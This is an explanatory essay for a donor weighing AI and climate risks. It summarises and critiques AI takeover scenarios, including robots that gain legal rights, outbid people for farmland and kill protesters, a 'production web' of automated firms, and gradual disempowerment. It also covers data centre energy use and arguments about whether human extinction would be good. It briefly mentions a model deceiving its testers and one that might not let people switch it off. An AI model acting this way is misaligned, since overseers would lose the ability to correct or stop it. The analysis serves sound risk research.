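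In the model, a person has a constant chance m of dying in each period, and humanity has a constant chance M of going extinct. A selfish person gives a benefit t periods from now a weight of (1 − m)ᵗ(1 − M)ᵗ, because both the person and humanity have to survive until then. This person doesn't care which of the two risks is higher. But most people also care about their children and grandchildren. If a family has just enough births to replace its dead, individual deaths no longer reduce the weight, which becomes (1 − M)ᵗ because the family will still be there to benefit unless humanity goes extinct.

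A higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient. A benefit fifty years away keeps 95% of its weight if the risk is 0.1% a year, but only 61% if the risk is 1% a year. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat gives people less incentive to invest in preventing it, which makes extinction even more likely. Thorstad similarly calculates that saving humanity from one danger is worth less when others remain.

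The result is mathematical and isn't based on observations of how frightened people behave. It also compares people who already accept that there is a risk. Someone who believes the risk is zero has no reason to spend money on reducing it, so persuading them that it is 1% a year should increase their incentive, even if raising the figure further would weaken it. Growiec and Prettner themselves point out that people often dismiss the risk of human extinction entirely because it has never happened.

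The effect also depends on how soon prevention pays off. With an extinction risk of 1% a year, a benefit three years away keeps 97% of its weight, so this kind of impatience would hardly discourage a donor from trying to prevent an AI takeover before 2030. It would be a much bigger obstacle to building a nuclear waste repository, or to cutting emissions for people who will be alive in 2080.

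## How advanced technology could itself cause planetary harm

So far the donor has been choosing between two problems, climate change and AI, with separate causes and remedies. The only link was that climate change might make an AI disaster more likely or harder to survive. Some researchers describe a future in which the two problems are hard to separate, because machines run an economy whose continued growth makes the Earth unfit for people. In that future, the friend who told the donor to worry about the planet first would be wrong to treat AI as a different subject.

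Such a disaster would be a by-product harm, one that nobody intends and that results from pursuing something else. Global warming is another example, since people burn coal to get electricity and this also warms the planet.

### A future in which nobody sets out to kill everyone

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill all or nearly all humans by who, if anyone, intended the killing. It could be a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, the AI itself, or no one. The paper illustrates these categories with short stories for people who ask how AI could kill everyone, and presents the stories as possibilities, not forecasts.

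The unintentional story begins in 2026, when language models handle most business correspondence. Humanoid robots become common from 2027. People grow fond of them, and more and more places give certain robots the same legal rights as humans. AI systems advise politicians who come close to promising to do whatever the AI recommends, and later some AI systems run for office themselves. In 2030 fleets of robots join the workforce as legal persons. They pledge their earnings to charity, apart from small dividends for the people who created and supported them. Robots soon do almost all valuable work and become the world's main producers and consumers.

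People are now a minority of customers and voters. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines becomes more profitable than growing food, so food supplies shrink. Pollution that is toxic to people but doesn't affect machines rises in some places. People protest without effect because they have neither money nor votes. Some turn to violence, and the machines quickly kill them "as pests". Within a few years of the world giving up farming, most of the remaining humans starve or die of other side effects.

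The killing of the violent protesters is hard to reconcile with the label "unintentional". Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if somebody means to kill a few people and almost everyone dies as a result. They can classify this story as unintentional because most of the victims die of hunger. But people might have saved the farms if the machines had not used force against them, so the story is about losing control of machines as well as about side effects.

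### What each step needs

The story has six main steps, and each depends on assumptions that could turn out to be false.

| Step | What has to be true | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do nearly all the work | Robots are cheaper than people at physical as well as office work, and governments let them take over | Laws or customers' tastes keep some jobs for people |
| Machines become the main consumers | Machines, or companies that no person really controls, receive most of the world's income | People go on owning the machines and live on the profits |
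| People lose political power | AI systems vote, hold office or write the policies that politicians approve | Voters refuse to share power while they still have it |
| Solar panels replace farms | Machines need more land than deserts and roofs provide, and can outbid people for it | Governments protect farmland |
| Pollution rises | Machines tolerate poisons that harm people, and nobody enforces limits | Chip factories and cooling systems turn out to need clean air and water too |
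| People starve | Nobody stops the process in time, and machines resist those who try | People see food prices rising for years and act early |

The probability of a chain like this falls quickly as steps are added. If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 50% a step, it is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. These percentages are invented, and a low probability for one chain doesn't show that the outcome is unlikely, since other chains of events could lead to it.

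The most doubtful step is that machines would have their own money. A robot that belongs to a person earns money for that person, who will spend some of it on food, so farming stays profitable. Without that income, people can starve long before the world runs out of land. The economist Amartya Sen showed that the rice supply was not exceptionally low in the Bengal famine of 1943, but many labourers could no longer afford to buy rice. Critch and Tsimerman reach the point where people cannot afford food by making robots legal persons, a status governments could refuse to grant.

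### Companies that trade only with each other

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, includes an earlier story without robot citizens. In it, software that helps managers make profitable decisions works so well that they let it do most of their jobs, and then other software and robots take over nearly everyone else's. Living standards rise in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs get generous payments. Companies that insist on keeping human staff can't match their rivals' prices, so they automate or close.

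Automated companies in mining, construction, power and transport then begin to trade mainly with each other, because other automated companies respond fastest. A mine sells metal to a robot factory, which sells robots to a builder, which builds a power station for the mine. Critch and Russell call this closed loop a "production web". The companies in it no longer need people as workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to keep people alive. Human directors can't follow what their companies are doing. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs, and it is using up farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

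Running out of oxygen is the least believable part of this scenario. Burning fossil fuels at today's rate would take more than 30,000 years to use up the oxygen in the atmosphere, and the fuel would run out long before then. Farmland and fresh water are much scarcer, and people already compete for them.

Critch and Russell classify risks by who is accountable. They first ask whether one group, such as a company or an army, is mainly responsible for the AI. If there is one, they then ask whether it expected a large effect, whether it expected harm, and whether it wanted harm. No single group is mainly responsible for the production web. Critch and Russell compare it with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and cut the value of the American stock market by more than a trillion dollars within minutes. People were able to reverse that damage.

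They also have a category for AI makers who knowingly allow pollution or resource depletion as a side effect of seeking profit. DuPont's conduct over PFAS is closer to this than to the production web. The distinction matters because a court can fine a company that knowingly pollutes, but when hundreds of companies each contribute a little, only a rule that binds all of them will help.

One problem with the production web scenario is that the companies still have shareholders. If profits reach them, they can buy food, so the web still has human customers. The companies could trade entirely without human customers only if they reinvested all their profits or their owners lost control in practice. Critch and Russell point to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find hard to regulate or shut down. That is a good example of an industry that is hard to control, but oil companies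 still pay dividends and sell petrol to people.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why owners, voters and governments might all lose control at once. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people today, and the paper gives two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they do badly if they let people starve. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

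If AI does the work, that dependence disappears and deliberate control weakens too, even if no AI plots against anyone. A strike has no force when machines can replace the strikers. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who earn nothing. These losses also reinforce each other, since companies that grow rich from AI can spend their profits on influencing politics and public opinion, and use that influence to grow richer.

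Governments that depend on oil revenue are a partial test of this idea, and many of them give their citizens little say. Norway taxes oil heavily and remains a democracy, but it was already a stable one when it found the oil. This suggests that people could keep their influence if they secure it before government revenue starts to come from machines, but would find it hard to win back afterwards.

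Planetary harm is only one possible outcome. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder one in which people stay comfortable, perhaps on a state income, while most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. They still call this an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its own future. In a harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so food and housing become unaffordable even though the world looks rich. The solar panel story involves the same competition for land, but in that story robots also vote.

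*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. That is far from certain. A country with mass unemployment might have riots, bank failures or a new government that closes data centres, and any of these could stop the investment that further progress depends on. But Critch and Russell's version partly avoids this problem, because in their story most people are better off until very late, and have little reason to revolt while a revolt could still succeed.

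Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. Making each AI obey its owner would not be enough, because a thousand obedient systems could still leave everyone but a few owners without work or influence. Research on keeping a single system from pursuing the wrong goal would reduce that danger but might do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, so a donor who finds this argument persuasive should be careful about which AI research to fund.

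### What data centres use now

AI runs in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.5% of the world's total. Electricity use at data centres built mainly for AI grew by half that year. AI's own share of the world's electricity is below 1.5%, because that figure also covers video streaming, banking and everything else that runs in data centres.

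The International Energy Agency expects data centers' electricity use to grow rapidly. Its *Energy demand from AI* (April 2025) projected that they would use 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3% of the world's electricity. The agency's newest forecast, the World Energy Outlook published in November 2026, raises this to about 1,000 TWh, with sites designed for AI causing about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

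How much this warms the planet depends on where the electricity comes from. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres in 2030, and coal to supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. In the European Union, renewable sources should supply about 70%. In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would cause about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2035. That is about 2% of what the world's power sector will emit, and roughly 1% of today's emissions from all fossil fuels.

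Data centres produce 1% of emissions, so cutting the other 99% matters far more for climate change. Steel and cement, which the donor's group works on, each emit several times as much as all data centres. A town next to a new data centre may still have good reasons to object to it.

AI's energy use has kept growing even though the energy needed for a given task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year. Replacing every ordinary internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year. But people now ask for videos and for AI agents that work through long tasks, and these can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short answer.

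### How far the growth would have to go

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. That heat is trivial on a planetary scale today, but it would not be if computing grew enough.

Data centres using 945 TWh a year in 2030 would release heat at an average rate of about 0.11 terawatts (945 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours). The Earth absorbs around 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, or about 122,000 terawatts in total. The heat from data centres would be less than a millionth of that total.

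One per cent of the absorbed sunlight is about 1,220 terawatts, some 11,000 times the figure for 2030, so growth would pass 1% after a little more than thirteen doublings. That would add 2.4 watts of heat per square metre, about as much extra heating as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air since 1750, and would eventually warm the planet by very roughly 2 °C.

The IEA expects demand to double between 2025 and 2030. The last column below shows what would happen if it kept doubling every five years.

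| Doublings after 2030 | Power in terawatts | Share of absorbed sunlight | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.00009% | 2030 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.02% | 2070 |
| 10 | 110 | 0.09% | 2080 |
| 13 | 880 | 0.7% | 2095 |
| 14 | 1,800 | 1.4% | 2100 |
| 20 | 113,000 | 93% | 2130 |

After eight doublings, data centres would use more than the roughly 20 terawatts that people now use for everything. After twenty, they would give off almost as much heat as the Earth gets from the Sun. The Earth would not be habitable at that point, so the growth has to stop sooner. The table shows how a harmless quantity can become dangerous within a human lifetime if it keeps doubling, though it is not a forecast. The quantity's present size is therefore little reassurance unless something limits its growth.

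Solar panels on the ground would add little waste heat overall, because they collect sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. The waste heat calculation applies to energy that would not otherwise have reached the surface as heat, such as nuclear power or sunlight beamed down from orbit.

With solar power, land becomes scarce first. A solar farm yields about 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night, so supplying 0.11 terawatts would take about 11,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Jamaica. Solar farms covering all the world's cropland, around 16 million square kilometres, could supply about 160 terawatts. If their demand doubled every five years, data centres would need that much after ten or eleven doublings, in the early 2080s. Even then, solar farms could be built in deserts before any cropland was used.

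Critch and Tsimerman's story moves much faster. For machines to need that much land by 2040, their energy use would have to double every year for a decade. Some parts of the industry have grown faster than that. The IEA followed 93 data centres built specially for AI and found their capacity rose tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts, according to Asianet Newsable. But 17 gigawatts is less than a fiftieth of one terawatt, and a small amount of capacity can double more easily than a large one. The agency expects shortages of memory chips and power equipment to slow the growth for some years. The whole story depends on whether robots that build more robots and power stations could remove those limits.

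Waste heat from data centres will not dangerously heat the planet any time soon, so a donor who fears an AI takeover by 2030 has no reason to consider it. If an automated economy does kill people through environmental harm, they will probably lose their income and political power first, and then lose their land to buyers who can outbid them.

### Proposals to make AI serve the planet

Most work on AI alignment tries to make AI pursue the goals people want. Several researchers think AI's goals should also include the state of the planet. The most radical proposal comes from Korecki, a researcher at Delft University of Technology. *Biospheric AI* (Korecki, 2024) assumes that AI should not harm humans and adds that "harming the biosphere harms humans", because people depend on other life as an organ depends on the body. It follows that AI should not harm the biosphere, even if only people matter.

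The thesis is too strong, because although some damage to the living world hurts people, some has helped them, at least for a long time. Farmers fed a growing population by clearing forests, and people who drained swamps got rid of malaria. The argument supports protecting whatever people depend on, which leaves out much wildlife.

Korecki also considers an argument based on the biosphere having moral rights of its own. He recognizes that an AI might then kill people because they destroy the biosphere, and he answers that humans are part of the biosphere, so harming them harms it. But he also writes that death is a normal part of nature's cycles and that real harm means fewer living beings in the long run. On that definition, wiping out humanity could count as a benefit, because humans clear forests. His argument from human interests is safer, because he begins it by ruling out harm to people.

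His more original idea is that engineers could build an AI whose body depends on natural cycles to keep working and decomposes at the end of its life. Such a machine would have no incentive to destroy the biosphere. This contradicts the assumption in the solar panel story that machines can tolerate pollution that kills people.

However, people already depend on the biosphere, and they have still warmed it and spread PFAS through it. An AI that depended on the biosphere might also look after only the part it needed, as a farmer may protect the wheat and poison everything else in the field. And a company that built machines without this dependence would have cheaper and tougher ones than its rivals. In the production web, competition drives out careful companies, so a law would have to require the design.

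Owen Gaffney and colleagues made a more modest proposal in Nature Sustainability in 2025. Under their "Earth alignment" principle, people who develop and use AI should steer it towards keeping the planet stable, since it could greatly help or harm the environment. The principle is a standard for judging projects and does not require an AI to hold any particular values.

In *Position*, a paper for one of the main machine learning conferences, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) turns a similar aim into working rules. She argues that AI should be "planet-centred", and her central claim is that a system can do exactly what its makers want and still make an ecological crisis worse. She wants safety researchers, who check whether an AI behaves as intended, to also check what happens when millions of people carry out the same intention.

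One of her examples is a drone that helps farmers use less pesticide. It works as intended on each field, but most small farmers can't get the technology, so large farms gain an advantage and buy up more land. Large farms tend to grow a single crop, and that kind of farming relies on pesticides.

Under her proposal, developers working on such problems would first map who and what the system affects and write down how they expect it to help. They would compare using the system with doing the job without AI. After release, they would watch for side effects and have a plan ready to withdraw the system. The demands would be light for simple tasks, such as turning wind turbines to face the wind, and heavy where the damage could be irreversible.

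She also predicts that in complicated fields such as climate policy, AI built for efficiency or another narrow aim, without regard to wider effects, will worsen instability more often than it reduces it. Others can test this prediction. Her examples make it plausible, but she picked them, and nobody has yet counted the cases on both sides.

### Whether human values are enough

One reply is that AI needs no separate planetary values, because people already care about forests and whales, and an AI that really served human values would protect them. Pérez-Ortiz agrees that human well-being depends on a stable planet, but she thinks a developer who counts environmental damage only once it threatens people will notice it late. She cites studies in which only 16% to 26% of AI ethics guidelines explicitly mentioned other living things, sustainability or ecosystems.

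Those studies counted what people wrote in guidelines, which is weak evidence about how AI systems behave, because a language model can also learn concern for whales from the books it trains on. The bigger difficulty is that people want things that conflict. Someone who loves the rainforest may also ask an AI to find the cheapest beef, and an obedient AI will find it because the request doesn't mention the forest. An AI that weighed the forest anyway would have to overrule its user, and many people would dislike that even if they cared about the forest too.

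In the production web, it barely matters whose values AI has. Hardly anyone wants the farms to disappear, but the companies keep going because each would fail if it stopped alone. If one company designed its software to protect nature, it would only go out of business.

### Whether AI will repair more than it damages

Another reply is that AI could do the environment more good than harm. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories and power grids more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) of energy by 2035, or 3% of global final energy consumption. That is more than three times what data centres will use in 2030. Technology companies also signed around 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and they are helping to fund the development of new kinds of nuclear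 reactor.

The saving depends on companies and governments removing obstacles, such as a lack of skilled staff and usable data, whereas the data centres are already being built. The IEA also estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. The possible saving and the possible increase are about the same size, and it is not yet clear which will be larger. The agency thinks energy policy and energy technology will affect demand much more than the growth caused by AI will.

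Emissions savings can also disappear when people change their behavior in response, which economists call a rebound effect. Pérez-Ortiz reports that self-driving technology cuts a car's emissions in use by an average of 21%. But people who can read or sleep in the car may travel more, and estimates of the increase for households range from 2% to 47%. Total emissions would fall by 19% at the low end (0.79 × 1.02 ≈ 0.81) and rise by 16% at the high end (0.79 × 1.47 ≈ 1.16). They would stay the same if people drove about 27% more. One study found that self-driving electric cars may emit around 8% more than ordinary electric ones once manufacturing and new roads are included.

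The outcome for cars could therefore go either way, and a tax on carbon or road use could decide it. Governments know how to use such measures, which is encouraging for efforts to reduce AI's environmental damage. But people could rely on these measures much less in an economy where governments were no longer accountable to them.

### What these proposals leave out

A misaligned AI that ignores its makers' instructions would ignore instructions about the planet too. Mapping a system's effects on farming, or checking for rebound effects, does nothing to stop a model that deceives the people who test it. Pérez-Ortiz accepts this, calling research on control essential and offering her approach as an addition to it. Her plans for withdrawing a harmful system depend on that research, because they work only if the system lets people switch it off.

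Controlling AI would not remove every danger. An obedient AI could help its owner pump more oil, and widespread use of obedient systems could still gradually lead to the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear. But the damage from the oil would be ordinary climate change, with the modest chance of ending humanity discussed earlier. It would become a different kind of danger only if people could no longer change course.

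So the two dangers are separate, even if both could ruin the land in the same way. The donor's steel and cement group could succeed completely and the automated companies would still buy the farmland, perhaps to build on it with clean steel. Preventing that requires work on who owns the machines, who can shut them down and whether governments still need their citizens. The two efforts overlap in one place. A law that protects farmland and limits poisons, and that binds every buyer, even one with no human behind it, would help against today's polluters and block two steps of the solar panel story. It would have to be in force while people could still enforce it.

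## Whether the harm people do counts against human survival

A law that kept machines from controlling farmland would save human lives, but it would also preserve an industry in which people kill tens of billions of animals a year, many of them after short and miserable lives. Some philosophers think facts like this count against human survival. If they are right, a donor who pays to prevent human extinction, whether from AI or from climate change, may be protecting a species that does more harm than good.

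The argument runs as follows:

- People do enormous harm to other living things.
- They will go on doing it for as long as they exist.
- The good that people bring into the world does not make up for the harm.
- The world would therefore be better without people, so preventing human extinction deserves little effort.

### May's case in 2018

The best-known version is *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, a 2018 New York Times essay by the American philosopher Todd May. He argues that climate change is wrecking ecosystems, that a growing human population is moving into otherwise intact places, and that factory farms create millions of animals that know little except misery. He sees no reason to expect these harms to diminish soon.

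May weighs the harm against things that other animals can't bring into the world, or hardly can. People wonder at the universe and study it, and they make music, paintings and books. He argues that the world would lose something if art and science stopped, even if nobody were left to miss them, since we take part in them because we think they are good.

He weighs art against the suffering and death of animals by asking how many people it would be right to sacrifice to save the works of Shakespeare. He answers that even one innocent person would be too many. He also imagines a bomb in the Louvre, where rescuers can save either several visitors or the art, and doubts that many of us would seriously consider saving the art. If art is worth so few human lives, he thinks, it can't be worth the suffering and death of so many animals, unless animals matter vastly less than people do.

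May concludes that human extinction might be both a tragedy and a good thing. A tragic hero such as Oedipus or King Lear does something seriously wrong but keeps our sympathy, and May casts humanity in that role. He calls this a possibility and says he isn't sure of it.

The Shakespeare test is weaker than it looks. Most people would refuse to kill one person to give that person's organs to five others, but that is because we think killing is wrong even when it would do some good, not because we value five lives less than one. The Louvre example avoids this problem because the rescuers don't kill anyone. But both examples compare lives only with art, and extinction would also prevent all the friendships, jokes and ordinary good days of everyone who would have lived later. May's essay leaves these out, although they may well be the largest consideration in favor of human survival.

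### What May changed in 2024

In *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, a summary of his book *Should We Go Extinct?* (2024), Todd May puts happiness first among the things people contribute. Dogs and cats can be happy too, but people can also be happy about finishing a project or about something that will happen next year. He believes that for most people happiness outweighs unhappiness over a lifetime.

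May also counts deforestation and needless animal experiments among the harms people do. He reports that Americans slaughter roughly 130 million pigs, eight billion chickens and 32 million cows a year, and calculates that a typical American eats about 22 pigs, 1,560 chickens and 65 cows in a lifetime. The figure for cows is about ten times too high, since his annual total implies around six, but chickens make up most of the animals eaten either way.

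More importantly, May changed his view on whether people can stop doing harm. In 2018 he wrote that ending the wrong "would likely require the elimination of the species", but in 2024 he says the harm isn't necessary. He says governments could cut back factory farming while making sure that poor people can afford other food, and that better education and jobs for women would slow both population growth and the clearing of forests. He is less hopeful about having far fewer people. According to Publishers Weekly's *Should We Go Extinct?* (2024), he expects that small, scattered communities would eventually find one another and grow back to today's numbers.

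Chicago Review of Books' *Making Space for the Question in Should We Go Extinct* (2024) points out that May never fully answers the question in his book's title. In an essay for Literary Hub, he stresses that it only *might* be better if people stopped having children. The philosopher Ian James Kidd, who reviewed the book in Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, suggests that the answer is yes if people carry on as they are, and no if they manage to live more fairly and sustainably.

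A conditional answer gives a donor little reason to stop funding work to prevent extinction, but a much better reason to fund the reforms. May says he raises the question partly to make the reforms feel more urgent.

### Benatar's argument against having children

The South African philosopher David Benatar is best known for arguing that being born always harms the person who is born. Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, makes a separate argument from the harm that a new person will do to others. Anti-natalism is the view that having children is always or usually wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* sets out the argument in three steps:

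1. If a species inflicts suffering and death on an enormous scale, and will probably keep doing so, we have a presumptive duty not to create more of its members.
2. Human beings are such a species.
3. We therefore have a presumptive duty not to create more human beings.

A presumptive duty holds unless there is a good enough reason to do otherwise. Benatar thinks such reasons exist very rarely, if ever.

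He cites genocide, war, torture, everyday cruelty, pollution and climate change as evidence that humans cause vast harm. He adds that people kill more than 63 billion land animals and about 104 billion aquatic animals each year, mostly for food. He estimates that an average meat eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime.

To support the duty itself, he asks us to imagine that someone bred an animal as destructive as humans. Nearly everyone would condemn the breeder. May uses a similar example, in which you know that your child would grow up to be another Hitler or Stalin. You would love the child anyway, but that wouldn't make it right to have that child.

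These examples are persuasive partly because they are extreme. Very few children grow up to be like Stalin, and an ordinary person in a rich country does most of their harm by buying things. A parent can also teach a child to buy different things, while the breeder can't teach the animal to stop biting. Benatar replies that parents can't know how a child will turn out. He is right, but people accept other activities that may harm somebody, such as driving, if those who do them take reasonable steps to lower the risk. On this view, parents have a duty to raise children who do less harm, which is weaker than a duty not to have children.

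### Svoboda on why wrongs outweigh equal goods

An obvious reply to May and Benatar is that people have also done a great deal of good. Toby Svoboda (2022) tries to answer this reply in *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy*. He uses "misanthropy" to mean the judgement that humanity is morally bad, which a person can make without hating anyone.

Svoboda imagines a space probe that discovers a distant planet full of life. One intelligent species dominates the planet and is driving the others to extinction. It knows this, and could prevent the worst at a manageable cost. But its most powerful members prefer short-term benefits for themselves, and most of the rest don't care much. Svoboda expects us to judge this species very harshly, and then points out that it is just like ours.

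Svoboda answers the objection that humans also have good features with the Asymmetry Thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, a morally bad feature counts for significantly more than a morally good one. For example, damage to 5% of a painting can take away far more than 5% of its value, and we condemn a man who abuses children even if he also does excellent charity work. Svoboda argues that people have committed many atrocities, which a great many others took part in or allowed, that many people don't seriously try to be moral, and that all this outweighs humanity's good features. He concludes that humans in general are morally bad, though he offers this as the most plausible description and doesn't claim to have proved it.

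Even if the Asymmetry Thesis is correct, it doesn't show that the world would be better without us. Svoboda considers a woman who has murdered one person and saved five others. He accepts that she has done more good than harm, but thinks the murder counts for more when we judge her. She may be a bad person, but if she had never existed, her victim would have lived and the other five would have died, a net increase of four deaths. Humanity could likewise be morally bad and still do more good than harm. Svoboda does not argue otherwise. He says his view describes what people are like and leaves all their duties to one another in place.

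### Whether humanity can be guilty

The claim that humanity deserves to die out treats eight billion people as a single culprit, though the richest tenth cause roughly half of all carbon dioxide emissions and the poorer half cause only about a tenth. ASLE's *Should Humans Go Extinct?* (2024) summarises an interview about May's book in which he discusses how inexact the word "we" is in his question. Kidd reports May's view that the United States and similar countries show where the rest of the world is heading. That may be right, but a rice farmer in Bangladesh isn't to blame for what her grandchildren may one day buy.

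Svoboda gives a better reply, that people shouldn't escape judgement by blaming capitalism, religion or some other force, because people create these institutions and keep them going. He judges the species as a whole and allows for exceptions. That may be enough for a general description. "The army behaved brutally" can be true even if some soldiers refused to shoot, but it wouldn't justify executing every soldier.

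Philosophers who think a group can be guilty usually mean one that can make decisions, such as a company whose directors can vote to stop polluting. Humanity has no body that makes decisions for it, which complicates the suggestion in May's 2024 book, quoted by Kidd, that extinction could be "a proper retribution". That punishment would fall on rice farmers as well as oil executives, and on children who have done nothing wrong.

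People who don't yet exist can't inherit the blame for harm done today. Someone born in 2200 will have had no part in the factory farms of 2026. They might inherit a duty to give something back, as the heir to a stolen painting must return it despite not being the thief, but that duty wouldn't be a reason for humanity to die out.

Svoboda argues that a species can be bad even if nobody is to blame. If we learned that the people who planned a genocide had no free will, the genocide would still have been a moral horror. But if no one is to blame, there is no one to punish, and the only reason left for welcoming extinction is to prevent future harm. That reason depends on a forecast that people will go on doing more harm than good.

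Inequality in how much harm people do also matters to this forecast. If some people already live good lives while emitting little and eating no factory-farmed meat, human life does not require the harm.

### Whether people could stop

*Against Human Extinction*, published in Current Affairs, is an angry reply to May's 2018 essay. It objects that May offers no argument for his claim that the harm will last as long as we do, and calls it strange to treat ending the species as more achievable than ending factory farming. People have existed for about 200,000 years, but industrial animal farming began within living memory. The reply blames institutions that people made and can change, above all an economy that puts profit before the planet, and cites a book by Jacy Reese that argues we could end the slaughter of animals within a few hundred years. It also warns that pessimism is dangerous, because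 people who believe their only choices are suicide and devastation will choose devastation.

This account slightly understates the harm people did in the past. Hunters probably helped to wipe out many of the largest land animals thousands of years before factories existed. Svoboda adds that atrocities have continued under many economic systems and religions, so we can't blame them on one institution that has got out of control. Still, the case against humanity depends on the scale of the harm, which is recent.

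When people could stop doing something harmful, it is natural to object to their behaviour and not to their existence. If a neighbour plays the drums all night, we want the drumming to stop. But a donor deciding whether to help humanity survive also needs to know what people will do. Philosophers discuss a similar problem, in which a professor is asked to review a book. She could write an excellent review, but if she accepts, she will never finish it. Some philosophers think she should accept because she could do it well, and others think she should refuse because she won't. The donor is more like the editor choosing a reviewer. Since the editor can't write the review for her, her record matters more to that choice than her ability.

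Showing that people could change is therefore not enough. The worse the harm is, the more likely they need to be to change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each century of human life adds 1 unit of good, harm to animals subtracts 10 units a century while it lasts, and humanity survives for another 100 centuries.

| When the harm ends | Good | Harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 centuries | 100 | 30 | +70 |
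| After 10 centuries | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Never | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

If the harm either ends after three centuries or, with probability q, never ends, the expected balance is 70 × (1 − q) − 900 × q. This is positive only if q is below about 7%, so a supporter of human survival would have to be very confident in reform. If the harm is only twice as large as the good, the balance is 94 if the harm ends after three centuries and −100 if it never does, and the expected balance stays positive for q up to about 48%. The conclusion therefore depends on a partly moral judgement about how the harm compares with the good, and on a forecast of human behaviour over thousands of years.

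In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield thinks that it could one day be better for the species to end sooner, for example when the dying Sun makes decent lives impossible. But he thinks ten or twenty miserable generations would not be reason enough, because later ones might flourish. Similarly, three more centuries of factory farming would be terrible, but they wouldn't settle whether the thousands of years after them were worth having.

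### Whether anyone can weigh the good against the harm

Kidd thinks that May doesn't need to weigh good against harm. He points to David Cooper's book *Animals and Misanthropy*, which condemns humanity by describing failings such as greed, hatred and mindlessness and showing how pervasive they are in ordinary life. We don't need to add up the happiness of people and pigs to see that hurting animals needlessly is wrong. Svoboda also doubts that anyone could measure the badness of a murder against the goodness of a gift to charity.

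We can condemn cruelty without measuring it. But the claim that the world would be better without people can only be supported by comparing the world with people to the world without them. A misanthrope who refuses to make that comparison can still say that humanity is bad, but not that extinction would be an improvement.

Benatar allows that a large enough good could defeat the presumptive duty not to have children, but he makes this condition very hard to meet. He thinks it would take many more than two saved lives to make up for one murder, and that benefits to future generations don't count, because those generations would not exist if everyone did their duty.

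Excluding future benefits is hard to defend. If people died out, the chickens that would have hatched on factory farms in 2060 would never exist, just like future people. If it is no loss when a happy person is never born, we need a reason to think it is a gain when a suffering chicken never hatches. Benatar's answer, in other work, is that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. Critics such as Thaddeus Metz treat the two alike, so that the absence of pain is merely not bad and the absence of pleasure merely not good. For farmed animals, at least, the misanthropic argument seems to need Benatar's more controversial view.

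May expects animal suffering to fall radically if people die out. That is very likely for pigs and chickens, once the abandoned ones have died. It is less clear for wild animals, because more of them would live on the land people left, and many die young from hunger, disease or predators.

Most of the measurable suffering in these arguments comes from farms, and comparatively little from planetary harm. If someone invented cheap meat that required no animals, much of the case against human survival would disappear, even though the planet would still be about 1.5 °C warmer. Someone who values species and ecosystems for their own sake would still object, but for different reasons from May, whose argument is mainly about conscious animals.

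### Repair as a reason to survive

Another reply is that people who cause damage should stay and put it right. The Delight Springs blog post *Should We Go Extinct?* (2026) asks whether dying out would mean abandoning our responsibility to future life to clean up the mess. Kidd puts a similar question to May, though he admits that people have so far been keener to cause damage than to repair it.

Human extinction would be a poor way to make amends for the harm people have done to the planet. The carbon dioxide would stay in the air, with nobody to remove it. Rare animals in breeding programmes would starve in their cages, and the containers of nuclear waste on the beach at San Onofre would eventually rust. Similarly, when a company poisons a river, we usually want it to stay in business at least until it has paid for the cleanup.

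Repair is a reason for humanity to survive only if people repair more than they go on damaging, just as the company also has to stop poisoning the river. This reply therefore depends on the same forecast as the case for reform. It also applies to some harms much better than others. People can restore a wetland or release oryx into the desert, but they can't compensate pigs they have already killed for food. And the duty to repair would end when the work was done, perhaps after some thousands of years, so it could not by itself justify humanity surviving for millions.

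### Whether anyone may bring extinction about

Even if the world would be better without people, it would not follow that anyone may kill them or that we should let them die. A cruel landlord's death might improve the lives of a hundred tenants, but poisoning him would still be murder, and a doctor would still have to treat him if he fell ill.

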